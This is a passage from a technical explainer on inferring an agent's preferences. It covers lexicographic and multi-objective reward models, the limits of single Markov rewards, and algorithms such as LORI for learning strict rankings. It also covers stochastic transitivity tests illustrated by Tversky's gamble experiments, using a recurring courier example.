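This resembles the usual formula for discounted reward, but r and u are vectors, and a matrix Γ replaces the discount factor γ. An MDP with rewards of this kind is called a lexicographic MDP. In the safety-first case, the first component tracks the probability of disaster, and the second counts a reward only if the agent stays safe afterwards. A reward of 10 followed by a 10 per cent risk of disaster therefore counts as 9.

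Like an ordinary MDP, a finite lexicographic MDP has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting point. There may be no such policy when an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another. Suppose a courier must keep injuries to an average of 1.5 per 10,000 trips and wants the shortest trips within that limit. Always taking route B averages 30 minutes, and always taking route C breaks the limit. Taking each on half the trips meets the limit exactly and averages 25 minutes, which is faster than any single route that meets the limit.

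The proof for lexicographic MDPs assumes that the agent discounts every component. The safety-first utility doesn't discount the probability of disaster, so that case needs a further assumption, such as a maximum length for trips.

### Which policy orders fit one reward

The standard reward in an MDP is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one Markov reward can replace several. They consider rewards R₁ to Rₖ and any rule that ranks policies by their expected totals J₁ to Jₖ. They prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same policy order in the same environment, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too.

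The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected total of any reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. If a single reward R replaces the others, two policies that tie on all of J₁ to Jₖ must also tie under R. By linear algebra, R's total must then be a weighted sum of the original totals, plus perhaps a constant. Similarly, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

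Many reasonable aims don't correspond to a weighted sum:

| Aim | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, then the second if the first is tied, and so on | The other rewards never distinguish between policies, or they give the same or exactly the opposite order |
| Worst case | By the lowest of the expected totals | The same reward has the lowest total under every policy |
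| Thresholds | By how many totals reach their targets | Each target is within reach of every policy or of none |
| Constraint | By the first reward until it reaches a target, then by the second | Both rewards give the same order, no policy exceeds the target, or every policy reaches it |

The lexicographic result follows from a calculation like the one for gambles. Suppose one policy always takes A, and another takes B on 99 per cent of days and C on the rest. The safety-first courier prefers the first policy, because it has 1 injury per 10,000 trips and the second has 1.01. But the first policy is 10.1 minutes slower on average, so a weighted sum ranks it higher only if w is above 1,010. If the second policy takes C on only 0.01 per cent of days, w must be above 100,010. The required weight keeps growing as C's share shrinks, so no weight is high enough for every mixture. Ignoring minutes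 would leave A and B tied.

For the worst-case aim, suppose a dispatcher can send each day's work, worth 10 to whoever gets it, to either of two riders. Always choosing the same rider leaves the other with nothing, while choosing at random gives each an average of 5. A dispatcher who cares about the worse-off rider therefore prefers to choose at random. But under any weighted sum of the riders' earnings, the random policy's score is the average of the scores for always choosing one rider and always choosing the other, so it cannot score higher than both.

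Skalse and Abate point out that most methods for learning rewards fit a single Markov reward, and so are misspecified for agents with aims like these.

### Risk, possibility and other tasks

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. An agent might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists represent such preferences by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can have this effect over all conceivable trajectories when γ is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank every trajectory in the same order, their totals can differ only in zero point and unit. Roughly, this is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not take past earnings into account. A new reward may work when the environment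 allows only some trajectories, for instance if each state can be reached in just one way and so records the past, but it has to fit that particular environment.

Other aims concern what the agent could do, not just what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. For example, someone might tell the courier always to stay where it is possible to get home. In any one city, we could list the streets that have no way back and penalize the courier for entering them. But if the one-way system changes, the list will be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward can express a modal task, but no single reward can do so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

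In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied a broader range of tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. They found examples of all three that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a courier passes two junctions, and the dispatcher accepts turning left at both or right at both, but not one of each. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make left and right equally good at each junction, so the mixed policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues also developed efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists.

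### Why a large enough weight still works

No weight reproduces the safety-first courier's whole policy order, yet a large enough weight reproduces the courier's best policies in any finite MDP. To see why, let J₁ be a policy's expected total for safety and J₂ its expected total for speed, and score policies by WJ₁ + J₂:

1. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, which take the same action every time they are in a given state. With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ of them.
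2. A weighted sum of rewards is itself an ordinary reward. So for any weight W, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains.
3. Let δ be the difference in J₁ between the safest deterministic policies and the next safest. Let M be the largest difference in J₂ between any two deterministic policies.
4. If W is greater than M/δ, switching from a safest policy to a less safe one costs at least Wδ, which is more than M, and gains at most M. The best deterministic policies are therefore among the safest.
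5. The safest policies all have the same J₁, so the score ranks them by J₂, as the safety-first courier does.

Random policies don't change this result. The totals for a random policy are averages of the totals for deterministic ones, so it can be optimal only if it averages over policies that are already optimal. (If all policies are equally safe, any positive W works.)

The two results are compatible because there is a smallest gap in safety between deterministic policies, while the gap between random ones can be arbitrarily small. The policy that took C on 0.01 per cent of days required a huge weight because it was almost as safe as always taking A. An optimal courier follows neither policy when all four routes are open, so the observer never sees how the courier would rank them.

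Optimal behaviour in one finite environment therefore cannot show that an agent has a strict ranking. The same is true of any finite number of such environments, because the largest weight that any of them requires works in all of them. A noisy agent usually reveals more, but the Boltzmann-rational model gives each option a single value, so it cannot represent a strict ranking of all policies. An observer can infer such a ranking only if the behavioural model includes it.

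The argument can fail if the agent has a continuous range of actions. Suppose that riding x km/h above a safe speed saves x minutes and adds x² injuries per 10,000 trips. A courier who gives injuries weight w gains x − wx² from speeding, which is highest at x = 1/(2w). That is 0.025 km/h for w = 20 and 0.0005 km/h for w = 1,000, but it is never zero. The safety-first courier never exceeds the safe speed. An observer can in principle tell the two couriers apart, but for large w the difference is too small for a speedometer to detect.

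Engineers may still have reason to avoid a large weight, since they often don't know δ or M in advance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) instead train agents with a separate Q-value for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions whose first Q-value is within a small tolerance of the best, then compares the remaining actions on the second Q-value, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite MDPs if the agent keeps trying every action and the tolerance is smaller than any gap between Q-values. That gap is usually unknown too, but a tolerance that is too large reduces the first reward by at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance.

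An agent trained this way may not appear to put safety first. In one experiment, Skalse and colleagues trained simulated drivers to minimise collisions at a busy junction and, subject to that, to reach their destination. The task was so hard that the drivers collided about as often as a random driver, but they still got better at reaching their destination. An observer who assumed they drove optimally would conclude they cared little about collisions.

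### Rankings with gaps

An agent may also have no view on how two options compare. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a parent who considers one option at least as good as another only if every child does. The parent's preferences are transitive, but incomplete whenever the children disagree. Similarly, a courier might prefer one route to another only if it is at least as good on both injuries and minutes, and better on one. This courier prefers B to A, but cannot rank either against C, which is faster but more dangerous.

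No utility function represents this ranking exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that gives the preferred gamble a higher value whenever the agent prefers one to another. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. For this courier, any positive w correctly puts B above A but also ranks B against C, which the courier doesn't do.

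When such a courier has to choose between A and C, the choice alone doesn't show whether the courier is indifferent or has no ranking of the two. The observer can test this by replacing A with B, a slightly improved version of it. An indifferent courier who prefers B to A must, by transitivity, also prefer B to C. A courier who doesn't rank A against C may still choose either B or C.

If the data list every route the courier would accept, Sen's property β gives the same test. Both A and C are acceptable when only those two are open. When B opens as well, C is still acceptable but A is not, because B is just as safe as A and faster. This violates β, which a complete and transitive ordering always satisfies.

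Choice frequencies can also reveal a gap in the ranking. Suppose the courier chooses at random between routes that the ranking doesn't compare. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, taking A and C equally often implies w = 20, but taking B and C equally often implies w = 10, so no single weight fits both. If w were 20 and β were 0.1, the courier would take B over C 73 per cent of the time.

A courier who ignores small differences can produce a similar pattern. Suppose w is 15 and the courier has a preference only when two scores differ by more than 8. The scores are −55 for A, −45 for B and −50 for C, so this courier prefers B to A but will take either option when one of the two is C. A larger improvement to A distinguishes the two explanations. If new traffic lights cut A to 22 minutes, its score rises to −37, and the courier who ignores small differences now prefers it to C. The courier with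 a gap in the ranking still has no preference, because C is still two minutes faster but more dangerous.

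## Inferring a strict ranking of aims

An observer who suspects that an agent ranks its aims strictly can build this into the behavioural model. The task is easiest when the observer already knows which attributes might matter and which direction is better on each, and only has to find their order of priority. Suppose the observer of the safety-first courier also measures how far each route climbs, in case the courier cares about hills:

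| Route | Injuries per 10,000 trips | Minutes | Metres climbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 10 | 20 |

### Finding the order of known attributes

The courier's original three days give six comparisons: B over A, C and D, then A over C and D, then C over D. A greedy algorithm builds the order from the top, never going back on a decision:

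1. For each attribute, count the comparisons in which the courier took the option that is worse on it.
2. Put the attribute with the lowest count next in the order.
3. Delete every comparison between options that differ on that attribute, because lower attributes cannot affect it.
4. Repeat with the remaining attributes and comparisons.

Across the six comparisons, the courier never prefers the route with more injuries, but prefers the one with more climbing twice and the slower one five times, so avoiding injuries ranks first. This explains every preference except B over A, since those two routes are equally safe. B is faster but climbs more, so saving time ranks second. No comparisons remain to test climbing, so the observer cannot tell whether it matters to the courier at all.

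Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that this algorithm always finds an order that fits the data if one exists. Suppose some order fits, and an attribute contradicts none of the comparisons. The order still fits after that attribute is moved to the front, because the attribute settles some comparisons correctly and leaves the rest as they were. The algorithm can therefore pick it without ruling out a perfect fit.

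The algorithm has to recount after each step. Psychologists have studied a similar rule, called take-the-best, as a model of how people make quick judgements, such as which of two cities is larger. It ranks attributes only once, by how often each points to the right answer when the options differ on it. Schmitt and Martignon give an example with three attributes and four comparisons in which take-the-best puts the second and third attributes in the wrong order. The second attribute gives the wrong answer in two comparisons, but the first attribute has already settled both, so those errors should not count against the second.

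### Too few comparisons, or noisy ones

With little data, many orders fit. Suppose the observer has seen only that the courier took A over C. A is better than C on both injuries and climbing, so four of the six possible orders fit, namely those that start with either of these aims. All four predict A over D, but two predict C over D and two predict D over C. The greedy algorithm would pick one of the four arbitrarily.

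*Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) uses voting among orders instead. One of its methods samples orders that fit the data and predicts the option that most of them rank higher. In simulations with 15 attributes and at most 20 comparisons, voting predicted new choices better on average than the greedy algorithm. After two comparisons, the worst orders from the greedy algorithm were right only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

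Voting allows for arbitrary choices between tied options, but it assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the courier also takes C over B once, no order fits all the data, and the observer must look for the order with the fewest contradictions. The greedy algorithm still finds it in this case (injuries, minutes, climbing, with one contradiction). Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the order with the fewest contradictions is NP-complete in general, even when every attribute is a yes or no. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the minimum number of contradictions.

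The greedy algorithm can make up to n times as many errors as the best order, where n is the number of attributes. Schmitt and Martignon construct a case with six attributes and six comparisons in which the algorithm gets all six comparisons wrong, while the best order gets two wrong. The algorithm delays the one useful attribute because that attribute contradicts two comparisons and the others contradict at most one each.

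These are worst cases, and with few attributes a computer can find the best order. Ten attributes can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but the errors that an attribute adds depend only on which attributes come before it, not on their order. An exact method can therefore work through the 1,024 possible sets of attributes instead. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) presents an exact method of this general type, called dynamic programming, and a faster genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies and recombines good orders. The genetic algorithm came very close to the exact optimum and predicted new preferences better than the greedy algorithm.

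### Looser kinds of strict ranking

People may rank their aims strictly without comparing whole attributes one at a time. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, describe two looser rules, which can be combined. A satisficing rule treats some levels of an attribute as equally good. A laptop buyer might put brand above price but see no difference between Dell and Compaq. A binary rule ranks individual levels instead of whole attributes, so the buyer can put "made by Dell" first, then compare prices, and only then prefer Compaq to an unknown make.

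A courier with a binary rule might first reject any route with more than two injuries per 10,000 trips, then compare minutes. This courier ranks the routes C, B, A, D. Neither putting injuries strictly first nor putting minutes strictly first produces this ranking. The score with a single weight w on injuries can't produce it either, because preferring C to B requires w to be below 10 and preferring A to D requires w to be above 15. A weighted sum can reproduce the ranking only if it gives each injury level its own value, so that going from two injuries to three can change the score more than going from one to two.

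The order of attributes can also depend on the options. A courier who compares safety first might compare travel time next if both routes are safe, but climbing if both are dangerous. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues study structures in which an attribute's importance and its preferred level can both depend on the values of other attributes. A common form is the lexicographic preference tree, which branches after each attribute. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) is part of a line of research on learning such trees, sometimes from sales records alone.

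### How well strict rankings predict people's choices

Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 imaginary laptops that differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. They fitted the various strict rules and a weighted sum to each student's ratings. A standard lexicographic ordering was adequate for only 14 students. Another 32 needed one of the looser rules, usually the satisficing one, and the remaining 23 needed a weighted sum.

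For the 46 students with some kind of strict rule, Kohli and Jedidi left out each laptop in turn and predicted how it would compare with the other 15. They measured accuracy by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if half of them are. The strict rules averaged 0.78 and the weighted sums 0.77, so both ordered roughly 89 per cent of pairs correctly.

This does not show that two-thirds of the students refused to make trade-offs, because Kohli and Jedidi assigned a strict rule unless a weighted sum fitted significantly better. Students whose ratings were inconclusive were therefore usually counted as having a strict rule. The comparison may also understate how well weighted sums can fit. A weighted sum with steep enough weights can reproduce any of these rules, but the standard fitting method they used often fails to find such weights. In one of their simulations,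 with 5 per cent of the comparisons reversed at random, a strict ranking matched 95 per cent of the data it was fitted to. The fitted weighted sum matched only 76 per cent, although the right weights would have matched as much as the ranking did.

A later study, *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019), found a larger difference in data from 137 people choosing between tablet computers. Its algorithm gives every attribute level an estimated importance plus random noise and sorts the levels by the result. It does this 1,000 times for each person and keeps the order that fits best. These orders correctly predicted 81.8 per cent of the choices not used for fitting, against 78.4 per cent for greedy orders and 76.4 per cent for weighted sums fitted with a mixed logit model.

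The same orders matched 94.7 per cent of the choices used to fit them, so they had partly fitted noise. This is unsurprising with about 30 comparisons per person and about 20 levels to put in order. Price came first for 46 per cent of people, brand for 31 per cent and another feature for 23 per cent. A single order for everyone correctly predicted at most 67.6 per cent of new choices.

### Learning the criteria as well as their order

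All these methods need a list of attributes. A doctor comparing two treatments may care about effectiveness and side effects, but an observer who sees only months of test results doesn't know how the doctor combines those results to judge either one. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduces LORI, a method that learns the criteria and their order together.

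LORI represents each criterion by a reward function and compares options x and y on the first criterion in three ways. Either x is significantly better, or y is, or the difference is too small to matter. The probability that x is significantly better on criterion i is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))).

Here rᵢ is the reward function, αᵢ measures how consistent the agent is, and εᵢ is a threshold. If the difference in reward is exactly εᵢ, the probability is one half. Exchanging x and y gives the probability that y is significantly better, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With two criteria,

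P(x over y) = P(x better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(x better on 2).

With one criterion and a threshold of zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With more criteria, it allows for mistakes but does not let lower criteria compensate for higher ones. Suppose the courier's first criterion is minus the number of injuries, with α₁ = 10 and ε₁ = 0.5. A and C differ by one injury, so the courier finds A significantly safer 99.3 per cent of the time and takes C at most 0.7 per cent of the time, however slow A becomes. A Boltzmann-rational courier with w = 40 and β = 0.1 takes C on 12 per cent of days at A's current travel time, but on 88 per cent if roadworks lengthen A to 80 minutes.

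LORI gives each reward function a formula with adjustable parameters, such as weights on tumour size and blood counts. It then adjusts all the parameters and thresholds together, in small steps, to make the observed preferences more probable. The observer doesn't need to specify which aim comes first, because either reward function can come to represent either aim.

The observer has to choose the number of criteria, but a few are usually enough, since a low-ranked criterion matters only when the options tie on all the higher ones. Hüyük and colleagues simulated an agent with ten criteria. The error in the predicted probabilities fell most as the model went from one criterion to three, and stopped falling after seven.

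### A simulated cancer clinic

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first aim was to keep the average count at five or more, and their second was to keep the tumour small. They chose treatments at random half the time, so their behaviour was far from optimal. An expert with the same aims then compared 1,000 pairs of treatment histories, with some random error.

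On 1,000 new pairs, LORI predicted the expert's preference 92.4 per cent of the time. T-REX, which learns a single reward from the same comparisons, was right 89.1 per cent of the time, and Bayesian IRL, which learns from the clinicians' behaviour, 88.1 per cent. Hüyük and colleagues also trained treatment policies on the learned rewards. The policy based on LORI gave a better result than the clinicians, judged by the true aims, in 71.5 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 65.7 per cent for T-REX and 75.1 per cent for the best possible policy.

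The test favoured LORI because the simulated expert followed LORI's own choice model. LORI's accuracy also varied by about 2.7 percentage points either way over the five repetitions, compared with 0.6 for T-REX, so a difference of 3.3 points is not conclusive. When the expert's preferences came from a single reward instead, allowing for a strict ranking made almost no difference to accuracy, with the two methods at 96.9 and 97.0 per cent.

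### Who gets a liver

The second study used real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. When a patient receives a liver, the observer can infer that the allocation system preferred this patient to the others on the waiting list. Data on 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers gave 2,450,718 such comparisons. Hüyük and colleagues described each possible match by two estimates: how soon the patient would die without a transplant (need) and how many days of life the liver would add (benefit).

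With a single reward, a patient who would die one day sooner has an advantage equal to about 1.6 extra days of benefit, at any level of need. LORI's first criterion depends almost entirely on need and its second almost entirely on benefit. The first criterion weights each day of need at 0.0139 and has a threshold of 0.8944, so a difference in need becomes significant at about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can compensate for a difference in need of more than about 65 days.

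The fitted numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the ranking is close to strict for realistic patients but still allows a trade-off. If one patient would die 100 days sooner than another, the model gives only a 62 per cent probability that this difference decides who gets the liver, so the sicker patient is favoured but not certain to get it. The first criterion also includes a tiny weight on benefit. Taken literally, this weight means that an advantage of 9 to 27 years of life, depending on how the published weight was rounded, would cancel enough of the 100-day difference to bring it down to the threshold.

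The priority on need also fits how the system works, since it offers each liver to patients according to a score of how ill they are. Clinicians can then refuse an offer and wait for a liver that would benefit their patient more. The inferred ranking therefore describes the combined result of the scoring rule and many clinicians' decisions, and may not match any one clinician's preferences.

### Thresholds can create cycles

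A drawback of LORI's thresholds is that ignoring small differences can make preferences cyclic. Suppose a courier ignores differences of less than one injury per 10,000 trips, and three routes have 1, 1.6 and 2.2 injuries per 10,000 trips and take 40, 30 and 20 minutes. The courier prefers the second route to the first and the third to the second, because each is faster and the difference in safety is too small to matter. But the third has 1.2 more injuries than the first, which exceeds the threshold, so the courier prefers the first to the third.

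Hüyük and colleagues give a noisy example of the same kind. Both thresholds and both values of α are 1, and the options have these rewards on the two criteria:

- x = (−0.6, 2)
- x′ = (0, 0)
- x″ = (0.6, −2)

They state that the agent prefers x to x′, x′ to x″ and x″ to x, each with a probability above one half. But their formula gives 0.483, 0.483 and 0.552, because the two options sometimes tie on both criteria and the formula counts those cases for neither. If the agent breaks these ties by tossing a coin, as in the cancer simulation, the probabilities become 0.531, 0.531 and 0.559, and the cycle appears.

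No Boltzmann-rational agent with a single reward can have such a cycle, so finding one would be evidence for a model like LORI. But allowing cycles also means that LORI can infer preferences that violate transitivity and so aren't an ordering. An observer who wants an ordering has to check the fitted thresholds or set them to zero, in which case the tiniest difference on the first criterion can decide a choice.

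### Inferring constraints

A constraint is a strict ranking with two levels. The agent first avoids anything forbidden, then pursues an ordinary goal among the remaining options. Hüyük and colleagues describe Scobee and Sastry's 2020 work this way. In that work, the observer already knows the ordinary goal and infers only the constraints.

An observer can detect a constraint from behaviour only when it forbids something the agent would otherwise be likely to do. Suppose the observer knows that the courier wants short trips, with β = 0.1 per minute, and wonders whether some routes are forbidden. Without constraints, the courier would take D on 64 per cent of days, because it is the fastest route. The probability of avoiding D for ten days in a row would be about 1 in 30,000, so a ban on D explains such a record far better. A ban on A would be almost impossible to detect this way, because even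 an unconstrained courier would avoid A for ten days 72 per cent of the time.

The observer must know the courier's goal to make this inference. If the courier dislikes injuries as well as long trips, avoiding D may be an ordinary trade-off, and the observer would then mistake a strong dislike for a prohibition.

### Several aims without a strict order

Other researchers allow for several aims but assume people trade them off. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) give each trajectory a separate total for each aim. They assume people compare trajectories by a weighted sum of these totals, with Boltzmann noise. Their method estimates a cone, or range of possible directions for the weights, rather than a single set of weights. The cone can include the weights of people who agree on which aims matter but not on how much each one matters.

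They argue that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of aims and to 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error in the direction of the weights. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

A small error in the direction of the estimated weights can still correspond to a large difference in preferences. Suppose the courier gives minutes a weight of 1 and injuries a weight of w, and an arrow represents the two weights. The arrow is 87.1 degrees from the minutes axis when w = 20, 89.9 degrees when w = 1,000, and 90 degrees if the courier cares only about injuries. An estimate accurate to three degrees cannot distinguish these cases.

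### Telling a strict ranking from a steep trade-off

A large enough weight on injuries reproduces the strict ranking of the four routes, and Kohli and Jedidi give the exact condition for any number of attributes. A weighted sum reproduces a strict ranking over all combinations of the attribute levels if and only if the smallest step on each attribute is worth more than the largest possible differences on all lower-ranked attributes combined. In the table of routes, the smallest difference in minutes is 10 and the largest difference in climbing is 20 metres, so a metre of climbing must be worth less than half a minute. If it is worth 0.4 minutes, one injury must be worth more than 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 minutes. A courier with w = 39 would then make the same choices as the strict courier, even if there were a route for every combination of these levels.

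The observer can extend the range by offering more compensation. Suppose the courier repeatedly chooses between two routes, one of which saves time but causes one more injury per 10,000 trips. The table gives the probability of taking the faster route for two Boltzmann-rational couriers with β = 0.1 and for the LORI courier described above:

| Minutes saved | w = 40 | w = 200 | Strict ranking with mistakes |
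|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | under 0.1% | at most 0.7% |
| 40 | 50% | under 0.1% | at most 0.7% |
| 80 | 98% | under 0.1% | at most 0.7% |
| 160 | over 99.9% | 2% | at most 0.7% |
| 240 | over 99.9% | 98% | at most 0.7% |

A saving of 80 minutes is enough to identify the courier with w = 40, but the courier with w = 200 looks strict until the saving approaches 200 minutes. Each refusal only raises the lower bound on w.

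Few routes can save four hours, but the observer can get the same information by comparing routes that differ less in safety. To a courier with w = 200, a tenth of an injury per 10,000 trips is worth 20 minutes. If a courier always refuses to add that much risk to save 40 minutes, w is probably well above 400.

A strict courier might accept such an offer because the difference in safety is too small to notice. To check for this, the observer can keep the injury difference at a tenth and vary the time saved. A strict courier who ignores that difference will take the faster route even if it saves only five minutes, if five minutes is enough to matter. The courier with w = 200 will usually refuse the faster route when it saves five minutes and take it when it saves 40.

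The observer can then fit both kinds of model to some of the choices and see which predicts the rest better. If the observer picks the held-out choices at random, a strict ranking and a steep trade-off may predict them equally well, as they did for Kohli and Jedidi's laptops. Holding out the extreme offers is more informative. For example, the observer could fit both models to savings of up to 160 minutes and test them on savings of 240 minutes. Even if a weighted sum also fits the smaller offers, those offers may leave w uncertain, so the observer should compare the probabilities the models give to the new choices, not just count correct predictions.

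The laptops in Kohli and Jedidi's study cost between $1,999 and $2,895. They note that the order of attributes depends on the range of levels offered, and that someone who puts brand first might still rank absurdly expensive laptops last. Such a buyer has a strict ranking only within ordinary prices, and an observer who never offers laptops outside that range will not learn at what price the ranking stops holding.

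## Testing whether one ordering fits the data

Comparing a strict ranking with a weighted sum assumes that the agent has an ordering. If choices contained no noise, a single cycle would disprove this. But people's choices are noisy, so an observer who sees the courier take B over A, A over C and then C over B cannot tell whether the courier made one mistake or has preferences that no ordering represents. The observer has to offer each pair many times and measure how often the courier chooses each option.

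### Conditions on choice probabilities

Let P(x, y) be the probability that the agent takes x when only x and y are on offer. Suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½. Four conditions, from loosest to tightest, restrict P(x, z):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least ½.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
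- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of them.
- The additive log-odds rule requires the log odds of x against z to equal the log odds of x against y plus those of y against z.

The additive rule follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference in their utilities, and these differences add.

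The triangle inequality comes from a different idea. Suppose the agent has a strict ordering at every moment, but not always the same one. Then, for any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The noisy courier took B over A on 73 per cent of days and A over C on 88 per cent. If an ordering lies behind each choice, it fails to put B above A 27 per cent of the time and fails to put A above C 12 per cent of the time. At least 61 per cent of the time it does both, and therefore puts B above C. The conditions make these demands on the remaining pair:

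| Condition | How often the courier must take B over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Triangle inequality | at least 61% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 73% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 88% |
| Additive log-odds rule | 95% |

Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each condition holding without the other. An agent who always takes x over y and y over z, but tosses a coin between x and z, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and violates the triangle inequality. An agent who takes x over y with probability 0.6, y over z with probability 0.6, and x over z with probability 0.4 satisfies the triangle inequality and violates weak stochastic transitivity.

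Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever P(x, y) depends only on the difference in utility between x and y and rises with it. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the utility gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so P(x, z) is at least as large as P(x, y) and P(y, z). Independent noise with the same distribution for every option makes P(x, y) depend on utility in this way, whether the noise is Gumbel or normal.

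Other random utility models can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose route B gains a new lane one minute faster than the old road beside it, and whatever affects one on a given day affects the other equally. The courier always takes the lane over the old road, and takes the old road over A 73 per cent of the time. The condition requires the courier always to take the lane over A. But the lane is only one minute faster than the old road, so the courier takes it over A about 75 per cent of the time.

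Violating a tight condition is therefore not always evidence against an ordering. Suppose a safety-first courier mistakenly takes the less safe route in 5 per cent of choices, whichever routes are on offer. The courier then takes B over A, A over C and B over C 95 per cent of the time each. Given the first two rates, the additive rule requires 99.7 per cent for B over C, so the choices violate it even though the courier has the same strict ranking throughout.

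### A cycle made of consistent orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). She can choose between an alumni centre (A), a library (B) and a coffee shop (C), and always prefers whichever is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so she has three orders, each a third of the time:

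| Order that day | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | no | yes | yes |
| CAB | yes | no | yes |
| Share of days | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Her majority choices form a cycle and so violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ordering is transitive every day. Three voters, one with each of these orders, would produce the same majority cycle, which is known in voting as the Condorcet paradox. The triangle inequality still holds, but with equality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

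A second professor takes A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of orderings can produce them, because any mixture that matched the first two rates would put A above C at least 80 per cent of the time.

Weak stochastic transitivity tests for one ordering with errors in fewer than half the choices, while the triangle inequality tests for any mixture of orderings. With up to five options and no ties, a mixture exists exactly when every triangle inequality holds. With more options, further conditions must also hold.

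Even when a mixture fits, other mixtures may fit the same pairwise choices equally well. An agent who takes each option half the time in every pair could be switching between ABC and CBA, or using all six possible orders equally often. An incomplete ranking can also produce the same pattern of choices as a mixture. The courier who prefers B to A but has no view on C, and picks at random when C is involved, chooses the same way as one who follows BAC half the time and CBA the other half.

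### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles that noise could not explain. He started from the lexicographic semiorder, a strict ranking of attributes that ignores small differences. The courier whose threshold for injuries led to cyclic preferences had a ranking like this.

Tversky used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
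|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and between distant ones by probability. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices tended to follow this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

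One student chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but chose *a* over *e* only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students had majority cycles, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

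In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from a group of 36, compared imaginary college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky tailored the applicants for each student, based on how large a difference in ability the student seemed to ignore. Cycles appeared in 30.7 per cent of triples, close to the 30.2 per cent that the semiorder predicted and well above the 19.9 per cent expected under weak stochastic transitivity.

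### Were the cycles real?

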